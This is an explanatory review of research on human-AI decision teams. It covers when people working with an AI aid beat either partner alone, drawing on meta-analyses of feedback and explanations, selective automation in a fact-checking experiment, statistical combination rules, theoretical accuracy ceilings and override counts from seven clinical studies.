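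Participants did have practice trials in the conditions behind 155 of the 370 effect sizes, and 38 effect sizes came from studies with more than one session. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants outcome feedback, although those studies had many conditions and supplied 98 of the effect sizes. Only three of the ten tracked how people's use of the aid changed over the trials, and the other seven reported averages for the whole session. None of the 74 compared people who received feedback with people who did the same task without it.

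Averaging over a session can hide learning. Suppose a team starts eight points below its aid and improves steadily until it matches the aid on the last case. The team's average is four points below the aid's, so a meta-analysis would show a shortfall that had disappeared by the end of the session.

A separate survey by Lai and others found outcome feedback in only 6 of 124 studies (5%) of human-AI decision making. But both the survey and the meta-analysis mainly cover recent research on human-computer interaction. Vaccaro told Berger's team that many other studies were left out of the meta-analysis because they did not report all the required scores. Feedback may be more common in human-factors research, such as the mineral-sorting experiments.

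### Feedback and explanations together

Berger and colleagues then compared the results of studies with and without feedback. They used a Bayesian method that fits many statistical models, some with an effect of feedback and some without, and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. The method also allows for publication bias. The table shows their estimates of g, measured against the better of the human and the AI. According to the analysis, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

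| Conditions | Estimated g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without outcome feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With AI explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Across all the studies, g was about 0.34 higher with feedback than without it (interval −0.01 to 0.69). The evidence for this difference is weak, because the data were only 2.4 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it did not. In conditions where people also saw the AI's explanations, the difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94) and the ratio was 21, which is strong evidence. In conditions without explanations, the ratio was 0.59, which is slight evidence that feedback made no difference.

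These results could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no detectable effect of explanations in 2024. Explanations may help people who get feedback and mislead people who don't, so the two effects would largely cancel out in an average.

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations draw people's attention to the features of a case that matter, while feedback shows them how far to trust the aid, in general and on particular kinds of case. Suppose an aid labels hotel reviews as real or fake and highlights the phrases behind each verdict. It is nearly always right when it highlights comments about the staff, but only half the time when it highlights street names. Without feedback, people can judge only whether the highlights look sensible, and they may look just as sensible when the verdict is wrong. If people get feedback but no highlights, they may learn that 4 of the last 30 verdicts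 were wrong but have no obvious way to tell what those four had in common.

A person who has both can notice the street names. They can then accept most verdicts and check only the doubtful ones, so the team gains correct overrides without adding many wrong ones. They still need some skill of their own, because knowing where the aid is weak does not help someone who is right less than half the time on the same reviews.

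### How far the comparison can be trusted

These comparisons are between different studies, and the studies with feedback may also have differed in their tasks, aids or participants, which could explain the results instead. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the average g was +0.46 when the human alone was better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better, a difference of 1.00. If the human was the stronger partner in, say, 60% of the conditions with feedback and 26% of those without, that imbalance would produce a difference of 0.34 even if nobody had learned anything.

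An imbalance of this kind would have to be much larger, about 60 percentage points, to account for the whole difference of 0.60 in the conditions with explanations. But only 24 effect sizes combine explanations with feedback, and they come from four studies. One was about predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and another used beer reviews, Amazon reviews and questions from a law school admission test. The other two used images. With so few studies, a peculiarity of one or two of them could change the estimate substantially.

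The intervals for both positive estimates include zero, so the analysis does not establish that teams with feedback beat the better partner. An average close to zero could also come from people who had only learned to copy a better aid. The only interval in the table that excludes zero is for explanations without feedback, where teams did worse than the better partner.

Berger and colleagues also looked at trial-by-trial data from three published datasets. They report that people did learn during the experiments, and that the teams' performance looks less poor once the analysis accounts for this. Following the same people over time avoids comparing unlike studies, but it doesn't show whether they became better at the task or at using the aid. Few studies in the meta-analysis share data in enough detail for this kind of check, and the researchers want a new review limited to studies that do.

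The title of the paper's December 2025 version calls human learning "crucial" for synergy, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The authors also call for experiments that vary whether people get feedback and what kind they get. To find out whether feedback causes the improvement, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without it, on the same task and with the same aid. A few researchers have done this outside the 74 studies.

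### Whether participants knew enough to decide well

Missing feedback is one way an experiment can leave participants without the information they need to decide well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should not call people's decisions biased unless a perfectly rational person could have found the best decision from the same information. Participants need to know what they can choose, what might be true and how the researchers will score their answers. They also need enough information to work out how likely each possibility is once they have seen the aid's output.

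The paper illustrates this with an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book 20 flights, using a model that predicts delays. The participants know that the model is 80% accurate, and that they will lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that runs late or turn down one that is on time. They also see the model's "confidence" in each prediction, but the number isn't clearly explained. Nobody tells them how often flights run late, and they get no feedback. The researchers then count how often people follow wrong predictions and conclude that explanations make people rely on the AI too much.

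The missing delay rate could reverse the best decision. Suppose, leaving aside the confidence figure, that the model correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights run late, 80% of its warnings are correct and people should follow them. If only one flight in ten runs late, the model gives 26 warnings in every 100 flights, and 18 of them are false alarms. People should then ignore the warnings and book every flight, because they would be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the model. In that case, knowing the delay rate would be enough for a person to beat the automation, and feedback would gradually reveal that rate.

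Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from the survey by Lai and others. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in every condition. Another 3 did so in some conditions, and 4 were described too vaguely to tell. Only 7 of the 39 used the same scoring rule to pay participants as to judge them.

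Some participants were also misinformed about how accurate the model was. Researchers often gave them its accuracy on other data, which was higher or lower than its accuracy on the cases in the experiment. In the fake-review study, researchers told participants that the mock-up was more accurate than it was. That error probably doesn't explain why the team fell short, because anyone who believed the higher figure had more reason to accept the mock-up's answers.

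Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed experiment can show that one group was more accurate than another, even if the participants lacked the information to make the best decisions. This criticism therefore does not refute findings that teams scored below their aids, but it means researchers cannot always blame the participants' reasoning for the shortfall.

People also need much less information to match an aid than to make the best possible decisions. If they know the aid is more accurate than they are, they can match it by accepting all its answers. Some of Carragher and Hancock's face-matching participants knew their system was more accurate than they were and still performed well below it. A lack of information is a more convincing explanation for failing to beat an aid than for failing to match it, because people can only beat it if they know which answers to reject.

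Feedback can supply some of this knowledge, but only slowly. Hullman and colleagues point out that people learn little from any one trial, so experiments that rely on feedback alone usually need many. Someone who sees an aid get 27 out of 30 cases right can conclude only that its true reliability is probably between 74% and 97%. Having seen only three errors, they know even less about which kinds of case it gets wrong.

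This makes the results of Berger and colleagues harder to interpret. If the experiments with feedback were too short for people to learn much, their results may underestimate what longer practice could achieve. But learning would also be less likely to explain why those results were better.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Long experience does not guarantee that people have had a chance to learn either. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment *kind* if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and *wicked* if feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in judgements that are quite inaccurate.

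Weather forecasting is a kind environment. Hogarth explains that a forecast does not affect the weather, so the weather that follows is a fair test of it (quoted in *Is teaching a wicked game*, a post on the education blog Learning Spy).

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells, as an example of a wicked environment, the story of a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. He was famous for recognising typhoid fever early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true, but only because he was spreading the disease from patient to patient with his hands. Each new case would have made him more confident in his method.

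The same authors describe a personnel manager who uses a test to select job applicants. In the terms used here, the test is an aid. If she could see how applicants with every score performed on the job, she could learn how far to trust the test. But she hires only people with high scores, so she never finds out how the others would have done.

Her own overrides would be just as hard to learn from. If she rejects someone the test recommended, she will never know whether that was a mistake. If she hires someone against the test's advice, she will see how they perform, but she may also give them extra support, which would make her decision look better than it was. More years of this would not correct her mistakes, because the results would still be missing or distorted.

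Many of the clinicians who failed to outperform formulas also worked in wicked environments, because they got no systematic feedback on their predictions.

Hogarth and colleagues claim only that a kind environment is necessary for accurate judgement. They look for the cause of any remaining errors in the person, who may be combining the information badly. The mineral-sorting participants seem to fit this description, because they gave their aid too little weight despite immediate feedback, although Hogarth and colleagues also note that small samples limit learning.

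Research on "simulated experience", in which people watch the outcomes of a random process one after another, is more encouraging. Hogarth and Soyer (2011) had participants use it on probability problems that people usually get wrong, and their answers were quite accurate. This suggests that people might understand an aid better if they saw it succeed and fail many times than if they only read its accuracy rate.

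However, besides learning a probability, users of an aid need to learn to recognise when their own judgement is better than the aid's.

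## The view that the work should be divided differently

People have to tell an aid's good answers from its bad ones only if they review every answer. On a third view, this review lowers teams' scores, because most of an accurate aid's answers are right and a person can only make those worse. The proposed remedy is to let the aid decide some cases alone and leave the others to people. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes this as a change of approach, in which designers divide the work according to the type of task and each partner's relative ability instead of asking how people can adjust to AI.

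*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, legal and ethical reasons aside, a person should take part if always following the AI would do as well. Supporters of divided work answer that people should decide only the cases they judge better than the aid does. Under *selective automation*, the aid decides the cases where its confidence is high. Under *deferral*, a model passes a case to a person when the person is likely to do better. Dividing the work was associated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis, but an experiment can show more directly whether the division causes them.

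### An experiment in fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants in the United States to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. The aid was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, without internet access. The researchers used the known answers to calibrate its scores, so that about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true were true.

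Participants saw each statement with the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They could also win a further $20, and their chance of winning it rose with the accuracy of their own probability estimates. After each statement, they saw the right answer.

The first stage had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each to measure V(x), the share of statements people get right when the AI gives a probability x that the statement is true. The AI alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), since it answers "true" above 50% and "false" below. A person should decide where V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x), and the AI should decide alone where V(x) is lower.

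Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They generally did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%, and worse when the probability was lower or higher, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. For example, when the AI gave a probability of 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, seven points above the AI. When it gave 81%, they were right about 79% of the time, two points below the AI.

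The economists then chose five arrangements to test and registered them in advance in an amendment to their study plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each arrangement. The table also includes the AI alone for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

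| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with the assessment reduced to three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

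The best arrangement outperformed the AI alone by 1.6 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, and more than halved the human work. It achieved synergy by the definition used here. People who reviewed every statement with the AI's help scored a point lower than the AI alone.

Showing people the AI's assessment of the cases sent to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. An assessment between 33% and 69% contains little information, so people had little to gain from it. Nearly all the benefit came from giving people the right cases rather than from having them work with the AI on a case.

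### Why people did worse on the confident cases

One possible reason is that people tried less hard when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this only modestly reduced the quality of people's own evidence.

Participants' overconfidence in their own evidence lowered accuracy more than their neglect of the AI did. The economists estimated what participants would have believed without the AI and how they combined that belief with the AI's probability. On average, participants gave the AI roughly the weight it deserved but gave their own evidence too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In a simulation, correcting this overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the AI raised it by 0.1. The registered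 plan did not include this analysis, and the pattern may not hold for experts. An earlier study of radiologists, also led by Agarwal, found that they gave the AI too little weight and were not overconfident.

A perfectly rational person who could see an AI's assessment would never do worse than the AI. Selective automation therefore improves accuracy only when people use the assessment badly, and teaching them to use it well would be an alternative. In this task, the two remedies could have raised accuracy to about the same level. The economists calculated that a formula making the best use of the AI's probability and the participant's own estimate would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best division of the work. Someone who learned to weigh the evidence perfectly, but became no better at finding it, would probably have come close to 75.3%.

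### Combining judgements by formula

Such a formula allows another division of labour, in which a person judges every case but a statistical rule makes the final decision. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents one for labelling pictures. The person chooses a label and states low, medium or high confidence, without seeing the machine's answer. The machine gives a probability for every possible label. The researchers use pictures with known labels to estimate how accurate each partner is, how closely each partner's confidence tracks its accuracy, and how far their judgements agree for reasons other than being right. The rule then calculates the most probable label for a new picture.

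Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two labels, "cat" and "dog", and that they are equally common. A person says "cat" with a level of confidence at which they are right 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3 for a cat. The machine gives "dog" a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1, for a dog. If the machine had given "dog" only 60%, the combined odds would have been about 1.6 to 1 for a cat. The person's answer overrides the machine's only when the person's evidence is stronger, so nobody has to decide in the moment whether to trust the machine.

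The researchers tested the rule on 4,800 distorted images, with 145 people and five image-recognition models. On the most distorted images, information about confidence and typical errors raised the accuracy of the human-machine pairs from 63.6% to 74.8%. The judgements of a person and a machine were less correlated (about 0.4) than those of two people or two machines (about 0.7), so each was more likely to supply information the other lacked.

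However, Steyvers and colleagues compared these human-machine pairs with pairs of people and pairs of machines, not with one machine alone. The human-machine pairs beat both only when the person and the machine were similarly accurate. Beating two machines is usually harder than beating one, because a second machine normally improves on the first. The comparison is also practical, since an organisation with a good model may find it cheaper to add another model than a person.

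When the judgements are correlated, a formula also has an advantage over a person who combines them in their head. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. If a doctor and a model have both noticed the same shadow on a scan, the doctor may count that evidence twice. A formula can correct for the overlap if its developers have measured it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same rule to language models and estimates the correlation from data.

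### Training a model to be strong where people are weak

Selective automation and statistical combination both leave the aid unchanged, whereas Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, proposed changing it. Earlier developers had trained a model to be as accurate as possible on its own, then worked out when it should consult a person. Wilder and colleagues trained the model jointly with the rule for when to consult a person, and believed they were the first to do so.

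They start with cases for which they have the correct answer and a person's recorded answer. For each case the system produces its own answer and a number q, between 0 and 1, for how strongly it leans towards asking the person. One version of the training minimises

error of [q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's answer] + c × q,

where c is the cost of asking. If q is close to 1, the model's own answer hardly affects the total. Training therefore does little to improve the model on cases that will go to a person, and concentrates on those it will have to decide itself. When the system is in use, it consults a person if q is high enough or the model is unsure enough.

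In a galaxy classification task, joint training reduced the combined penalty for errors and questions by an average of 39% for the simplest model in one family, and by about 9% for larger ones. In a second task, detecting the spread of breast cancer on 127 slides of lymph node tissue, the penalty fell by only 2%. More than two-thirds of the pathologists' errors fell within an identifiable tenth of the slides, or about 13 slides. A conventionally trained model was wrong on 29% of these. The jointly trained model got them all right but made more mistakes on slides that the pathologists almost always got right. Joint training helped most when the model was too limited to learn the whole task, or when one kind of error was penalized more than the other.

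Because of this trade-off, a jointly trained model can be less accurate alone than a conventional one. A team that beats its own model may therefore do worse than the best automation available, so the fair baseline is a model trained to work alone. These tests also used recorded human answers, and nobody worked with the finished system, so the results can't show how people would behave if they received only the cases that were difficult for the model.

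*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, despite much work on deferral and complementary models, empirical studies typically find no synergy. The fact-checking experiment is an exception and did compare the team with AI alone, but its AI was a general language model not trained to complement people.

### What a good division requires

Sending hard cases to people helps only if people do better on them than the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right about 62% of the time on cases where the AI was right 50% of the time. If they had been guessing too, dividing the work this way would not have reduced errors. But the cases that are hard for AI are often hard for people too, and in this experiment the statements on which the AI was confident also seemed slightly easier for people.

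Better AI also leaves people less to contribute. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would send a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. This may overstate what people would contribute, since the statements that still leave a better model unsure could well be harder for people too.

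The division also depends on the AI's confidence reliably indicating its accuracy. The economists could calibrate GPT-4o because they had the right answers to about 42,000 statements. An organisation with few verified outcomes, or whose cases change quickly, can't calibrate an AI as well. Suppose an AI claims 90% confidence on an unfamiliar kind of case but is right only half the time. Selective automation would send none of those cases to a person, even if people would have judged them better. In the experiment, calibration also removed one way for people to help, because the AI had no systematic overconfidence or underconfidence for them to correct.

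Even a well-calibrated AI makes mistakes, and nobody will catch them in the answers that are automated. The best fact-checking arrangement used the AI's answer alone whenever the AI gave it a probability above 69%, so nearly a third of the automated answers close to that threshold were wrong. This was acceptable because people would have made more mistakes on the same statements. Where some errors do far more harm than others, a designer might set the threshold much higher.

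Some organisations can't divide the work because rules require a person to decide every case. When the fact-checkers decided every case, their best score was about 72.5%, still below the AI alone. Such rules may also forbid using a formula to make the final decision, even if a person has judged every case. These organisations will continue to do worse than the AI alone unless people learn to use the aid better.

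### What training would be for

If Grove and Meehl are right about overrides, people who review every case would benefit most from learning to overrule the aid less often. Berger and colleagues hope that people can learn which of its answers to reject. Under selective automation, people need neither lesson for the cases the aid decides, and they need to know little about the aid to handle the rest. Training would instead make them better at the task itself, on the kinds of case the aid passes to them. The fact-checkers would learn to find and read evidence about statements on which the AI has low confidence.

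The benefit depends on what share of cases people still decide. If they handle 40% of cases, a five-point improvement in their accuracy on those cases raises the whole system's accuracy by two points. If they handle 5%, the same improvement adds only a quarter of a point.

Training could also change the best division. The limits of 33% and 69% come from people with about an hour's experience or less, whose accuracy improved very little during the experiment even though they received feedback. If training raised V(x), people would outperform the AI over a wider range of probabilities and should receive more cases. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest studying whether people can learn to give more weight to the AI or less to their own information.

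## How much a skilled human could add

Training can teach people to make better use of the evidence in a case, but it can't supply evidence that both they and the aid lack. The best score a trained team could reach therefore depends on how accurate the person and the aid are separately, and on how often they make errors on the same cases. When the aid is much more accurate than its user, even a person who uses it perfectly adds very little to automation alone.

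### The ceiling

For an aid that shows how strong its evidence is (graded evidence), the ceiling is the optimal-weighting formula, which assumes independent errors:

d'(team) = √(d'(person)² + d'(aid)²).

Many aids only answer yes or no, as a smoke alarm does. Their users can't tell a borderline answer from an obvious one, so they lose some of the aid's information. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best result for many pairings of a person with a yes/no aid, and found a simple rule that comes close to all of them:

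d'(team) ≈ √(d'(person)² + d'(aid)² − 0.3 × d'(person) × d'(aid)).

The 0.3 does not come from theory. Meyer and Kuchar chose it because it fitted their calculated values best.

If a person has a d' of 1.5 and an aid has a d' of 3, their combined d' with graded evidence is the square root of 2.25 + 9, or 3.35. With a yes/no aid, the rule subtracts 1.35 from the sum before taking the root, which gives 3.15. The table converts the d' values for this pairing and three others into percentages correct, assuming that both states are equally common and that there is no bias towards either answer.

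| Person alone | Aid alone | Ideal team, yes/no aid | Ideal team, graded evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.3% (d' = 1.5) | 93.3% (d' = 3) | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| 84.1% (d' = 2) | 93.3% (d' = 3) | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| 93.3% (d' = 3) | 93.3% (d' = 3) | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| 77.3% (d' = 1.5) | 77.3% (d' = 1.5) | 83.6% | 85.6% |

In the first row, someone who used a yes/no aid perfectly would add 0.9 points to the aid's score alone. In the last row, where the aid is no better than they are, the same person would add more than six points. Meyer and Kuchar likewise found that the gain is largest when the two partners are about equally sensitive. Training in the task itself also increases how much a person could add, as the first three rows show, where the aid stays the same and only the person's skill improves.

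The rule slightly overestimates the team's performance when the aid is much better than the person. For a person with a d' of 1 and an aid with a d' of 2, it gives 2.10, while Meyer and Kuchar's direct calculation gives 2.06. It also assumes that designers have set the aid's cutoff to suit the team. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, gives the exact method for an aid whose hit and false-alarm rates are already fixed. If the aid in the first row is equally good at recognising both states, the team's maximum accuracy by this method is 93.8%, only half a percentage point above the aid alone. In 1,000 cases, that aid would make about 67 errors. A person who made the best possible use of it would correct 10 or 11 of those errors but wrongly overrule 5 or 6 of its correct answers.

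Few experiments could detect gains this small. If researchers give separate sets of cases to the aid and the team, they need roughly 11,000 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 93.3% to 94.2% with the usual two-sided 5% test. The three mineral-sorting experiments together produced about that many scored aided judgements. At 30 cases per participant, the median in the 2024 meta-analysis, it would take about 370 people. For the two equal partners, about 600 judgements per condition would be enough. Scoring the aid and the team on the same cases lowers these numbers, but an experiment on the first pairing would still need thousands of judgements. A study that finds no difference between a well-trained team and a very good aid may therefore have been too small to detect one.

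The formulas also assume that the aid does not change how well people examine a case, but in practice it might. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment in which people seemed to discriminate differently depending on whether an alarm had sounded, perhaps because they looked more carefully after an alarm. A team could exceed the calculated ceiling if the aid showed people where to look. The ceiling would be lower if the aid made them look less carefully, and the fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did spend less time on a statement when the AI was confident.

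### Following the aid more, and choosing better

The ceiling shows what is possible but not how a team could reach it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive the conditions for synergy from whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right in each case. They prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision follows their shared answer whenever they agree, synergy occurs exactly when correct overrides of the AI outnumber wrong ones.

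This theorem states the bookkeeping rule for team accuracy. The data that Campagner and colleagues assembled to illustrate it matter more than the proof. In all seven of their clinical studies, doctors recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and then made a final decision, so helpful overrides can be separated from harmful ones.

In one study, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. Across 1,548 judgements, the radiologists were right 76% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time. With the AI's help, the radiologists reached 77%. They overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, a net loss of 36 decisions. They lost a net 10 more by occasionally changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed.

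The radiologists could not have beaten the AI's 80% just by following it more often across the board, because that would have removed right and wrong overrides in the same proportion. If they had given up half of their overrides at random, they would have been left with about 101 correct overrides and 119 wrong ones, a net loss of 18. If they had given up all of them, they would have matched the AI. To do better, they had to give up a larger share of the wrong overrides than of the right ones.

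The radiologist, the AI or both were right on 95% of the judgements, so a radiologist who always picked the better answer would have been right 95% of the time. Nobody could choose that well, and Meyer and Kuchar's rule gives a more realistic ceiling of about 85% for partners with these accuracies, which is about five points above the AI alone.

The radiologists hardly distinguished between the two kinds of override. When they and the AI disagreed and the radiologist had been right, the radiologist kept that answer 91% of the time. When the radiologist had been wrong, they kept it 84% of the time. These two rates show how much discrimination a team needs. Leaving aside the few changes to agreed answers, the team beats the AI if

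(share of right answers kept) ÷ (share of wrong answers kept) > (disagreements in which the AI is right) ÷ (disagreements in which the person is right).

For the knee scans, the AI was right in 284 disagreements and the radiologists in 223, so the ratio on the right is 1.27. The radiologists' own ratio was 1.08. The requirement is much higher for the person in the first row of the ceiling table, who is right 77% of the time and has an aid that is right 93% of the time. In every 100 cases, the aid will be right in about 21 disagreements and the person in about 5, so the person must be about four times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one.

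A radiologist could improve her ratio by giving up only the overrides she was least sure of. Campagner and colleagues call the underlying skill *metacognitive sensitivity*, the ability to judge how reliable one's own answer is.

However, the person with the 93% aid would have to move their cutoff nearly three-quarters of the ideal distance just to match the aid. If they moved it farther than the ideal, their score would fall back towards the aid's, but not below it. Someone with a much better aid can therefore lose several points by deferring too little, but by deferring too much they lose at most the small gain they could have added.

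### Seven clinical studies

The table gives the results of all seven studies. The last two columns show how often doctors kept their first answer when the AI disagreed with it.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team | Correct / wrong overrides | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 91% | 84% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 86% | 59% |
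| Endoscopy: risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy: inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 78% | 66% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 64% | 23% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 90% | 19% |

The last three teams achieved synergy. In each of those studies, the doctors alone were at least as accurate as the AI, although in the X-ray study they made only three more correct decisions out of 288. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate, every team did worse than the AI alone. Training would have to enable a team to outperform an AI that is more accurate than its human members, which none of these teams did.

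Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts point to doctors keeping too many of their wrong answers. When the AI disagreed with them in those four studies, doctors were willing to stand by their right answers. They kept between 85% and 91% of them, a higher share than in the colitis and colorectal studies, where the teams succeeded. But they also kept well over half of their wrong answers, and with a better AI there were more cases in which the AI was right and the doctor was wrong.

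The colitis study shows that a team needs little ability to tell good AI advice from bad when its human member is stronger than the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, the doctors kept 78% of their right answers and 66% of their wrong ones, so they rejected most of its good corrections. They were not much more selective than the radiologists. The team still outperformed both the doctors alone and the AI alone, because the doctors were initially right in most disagreements. The same doctors would have done worse than a 90% accurate AI if they had treated its advice in the same way.

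In the colorectal and X-ray studies, doctors were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The endoscopists in the colorectal study were 2.7 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, and the orthopaedic specialists who read the X-rays were 4.7 times as likely. A ratio of 2.7 would have been enough to beat the AI in any of the four failed studies, but it is below the ratio of 4 needed with the 93% aid. The specialists' 4.7 would exceed that, but it is based on only 97 disagreements.

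These two studies were also the only ones with a real AI. In the other five, researchers simulated the AI's answers, so its mistakes may have been less related to what was visible in the images and given doctors fewer clues about when to doubt it. With just seven studies, which differ in many other ways, this is only a possibility. The counts come from the same doctors judging many cases, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. In several studies, the counts also don't match the described design. For example, 12 radiologists judging 120 lesions would have made 1,440 judgements, not 1,548.

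The X-ray team also broke the rule that agreed answers stand. In 10 cases, the doctor and the AI had both been wrong and the final decision was right. In 16 cases, both had been right and the final decision was wrong. Campagner and colleagues therefore extend their condition. A team achieves synergy if its net gain over each partner from settling disagreements is larger than its net loss from abandoning agreed answers. The X-ray doctors gained 36 correct decisions over the AI by overriding it and lost 6 by abandoning agreed answers, so they finished 30 ahead.

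### Partners of similar accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) produced synergy in an earlier set of experiments by choosing test cases on which the AI would be about as accurate as an average participant. They pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that previous studies of AI explanations had used an AI considerably more accurate than people, and that the team never outperformed the AI in those studies.

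Researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Participants who passed a short screening saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and learned the right answer after each case. For the reviews, they earned five cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they scored above 90% or a dollar if they scored above 95%. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so nobody could earn a bonus by copying it.

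On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the team scored 89%, five points above the AI alone. Teams also beat both people alone and the AI alone on the other two tasks. Their improvement over people alone was only about 2% on the book reviews, compared with 20% on the logic questions.

Some of the workers also saw explanations, such as highlighted phrases, but these made no significant difference to accuracy. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. This weakens one argument for the view that teams simply need feedback. Berger and colleagues found their strongest evidence in only four studies, where people had both feedback and explanations, and this seems to be one of them. Everyone in this study had feedback, and the researchers assigned explanations at random and found no significant benefit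 from them. These teams may have done well more because the people and the AI were similarly accurate than because people had both feedback and explanations.

The participants who judged beer reviews seem to have used the AI efficiently. If two partners are right 82% and 84% of the time and err independently, their combined accuracy can reach at most about 89% with a yes/no aid and 91% with graded evidence. The comparison is only rough, since everyone judged the same 50 reviews and the AI made the same eight mistakes for all of them. Still, the participants came within a couple of points of their ceiling after 13 minutes' work, so they needed little training. The mineral-sorting participants, whose aid was more accurate than they were, fell well below their ceiling.

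The result also depends on the researchers' choice of reviews on which the AI did no better than people. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same reviews. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a team of unequal partners could in principle outperform its stronger member, if the weaker one made independent errors and could spot some of the stronger one's mistakes. They expected this to be harder to observe than with equal partners.

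### Errors in common

The book reviewers gained less from their AI partly because it was rarely right on the cases people struggled with. Two partners with the same accuracy can help each other a lot or not at all, depending on whether they make mistakes on different cases.

The ceiling formula has a standard extension for shared errors. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in the person's evidence and the errors in the aid's, then with graded evidence

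d'(team) = √[(d'(person)² + d'(aid)² − 2ρ × d'(person) × d'(aid)) ÷ (1 − ρ²)].

For a person with a d' of 1.5 and an aid with a d' of 3, the maximum accuracy is 95.3% at a correlation of zero and 93.9% at a correlation of 0.25. At 0.5 it is 93.3%, the same as the aid achieves alone, because an ideal decision-maker then learns nothing from the person's impression that the aid's evidence does not already contain. Two equal partners with a d' of 1.5 would still gain more than three percentage points at that correlation. In the experiment with distorted images by Steyvers and colleagues, the correlation between a person and a machine was about 0.4. If that figure applied here, the person could add at most about a tenth of a percentage point to the better aid's accuracy.

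The clinical studies suggest that shared errors are common. In the colorectal study, the doctors and the AI were both wrong on 13% of judgements, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. The overlap was also larger than chance in the other endoscopy studies and on the heart tracings, but close to chance for the knee scans and spinal X-rays. Some lesions are hard for both doctors and machines to classify.

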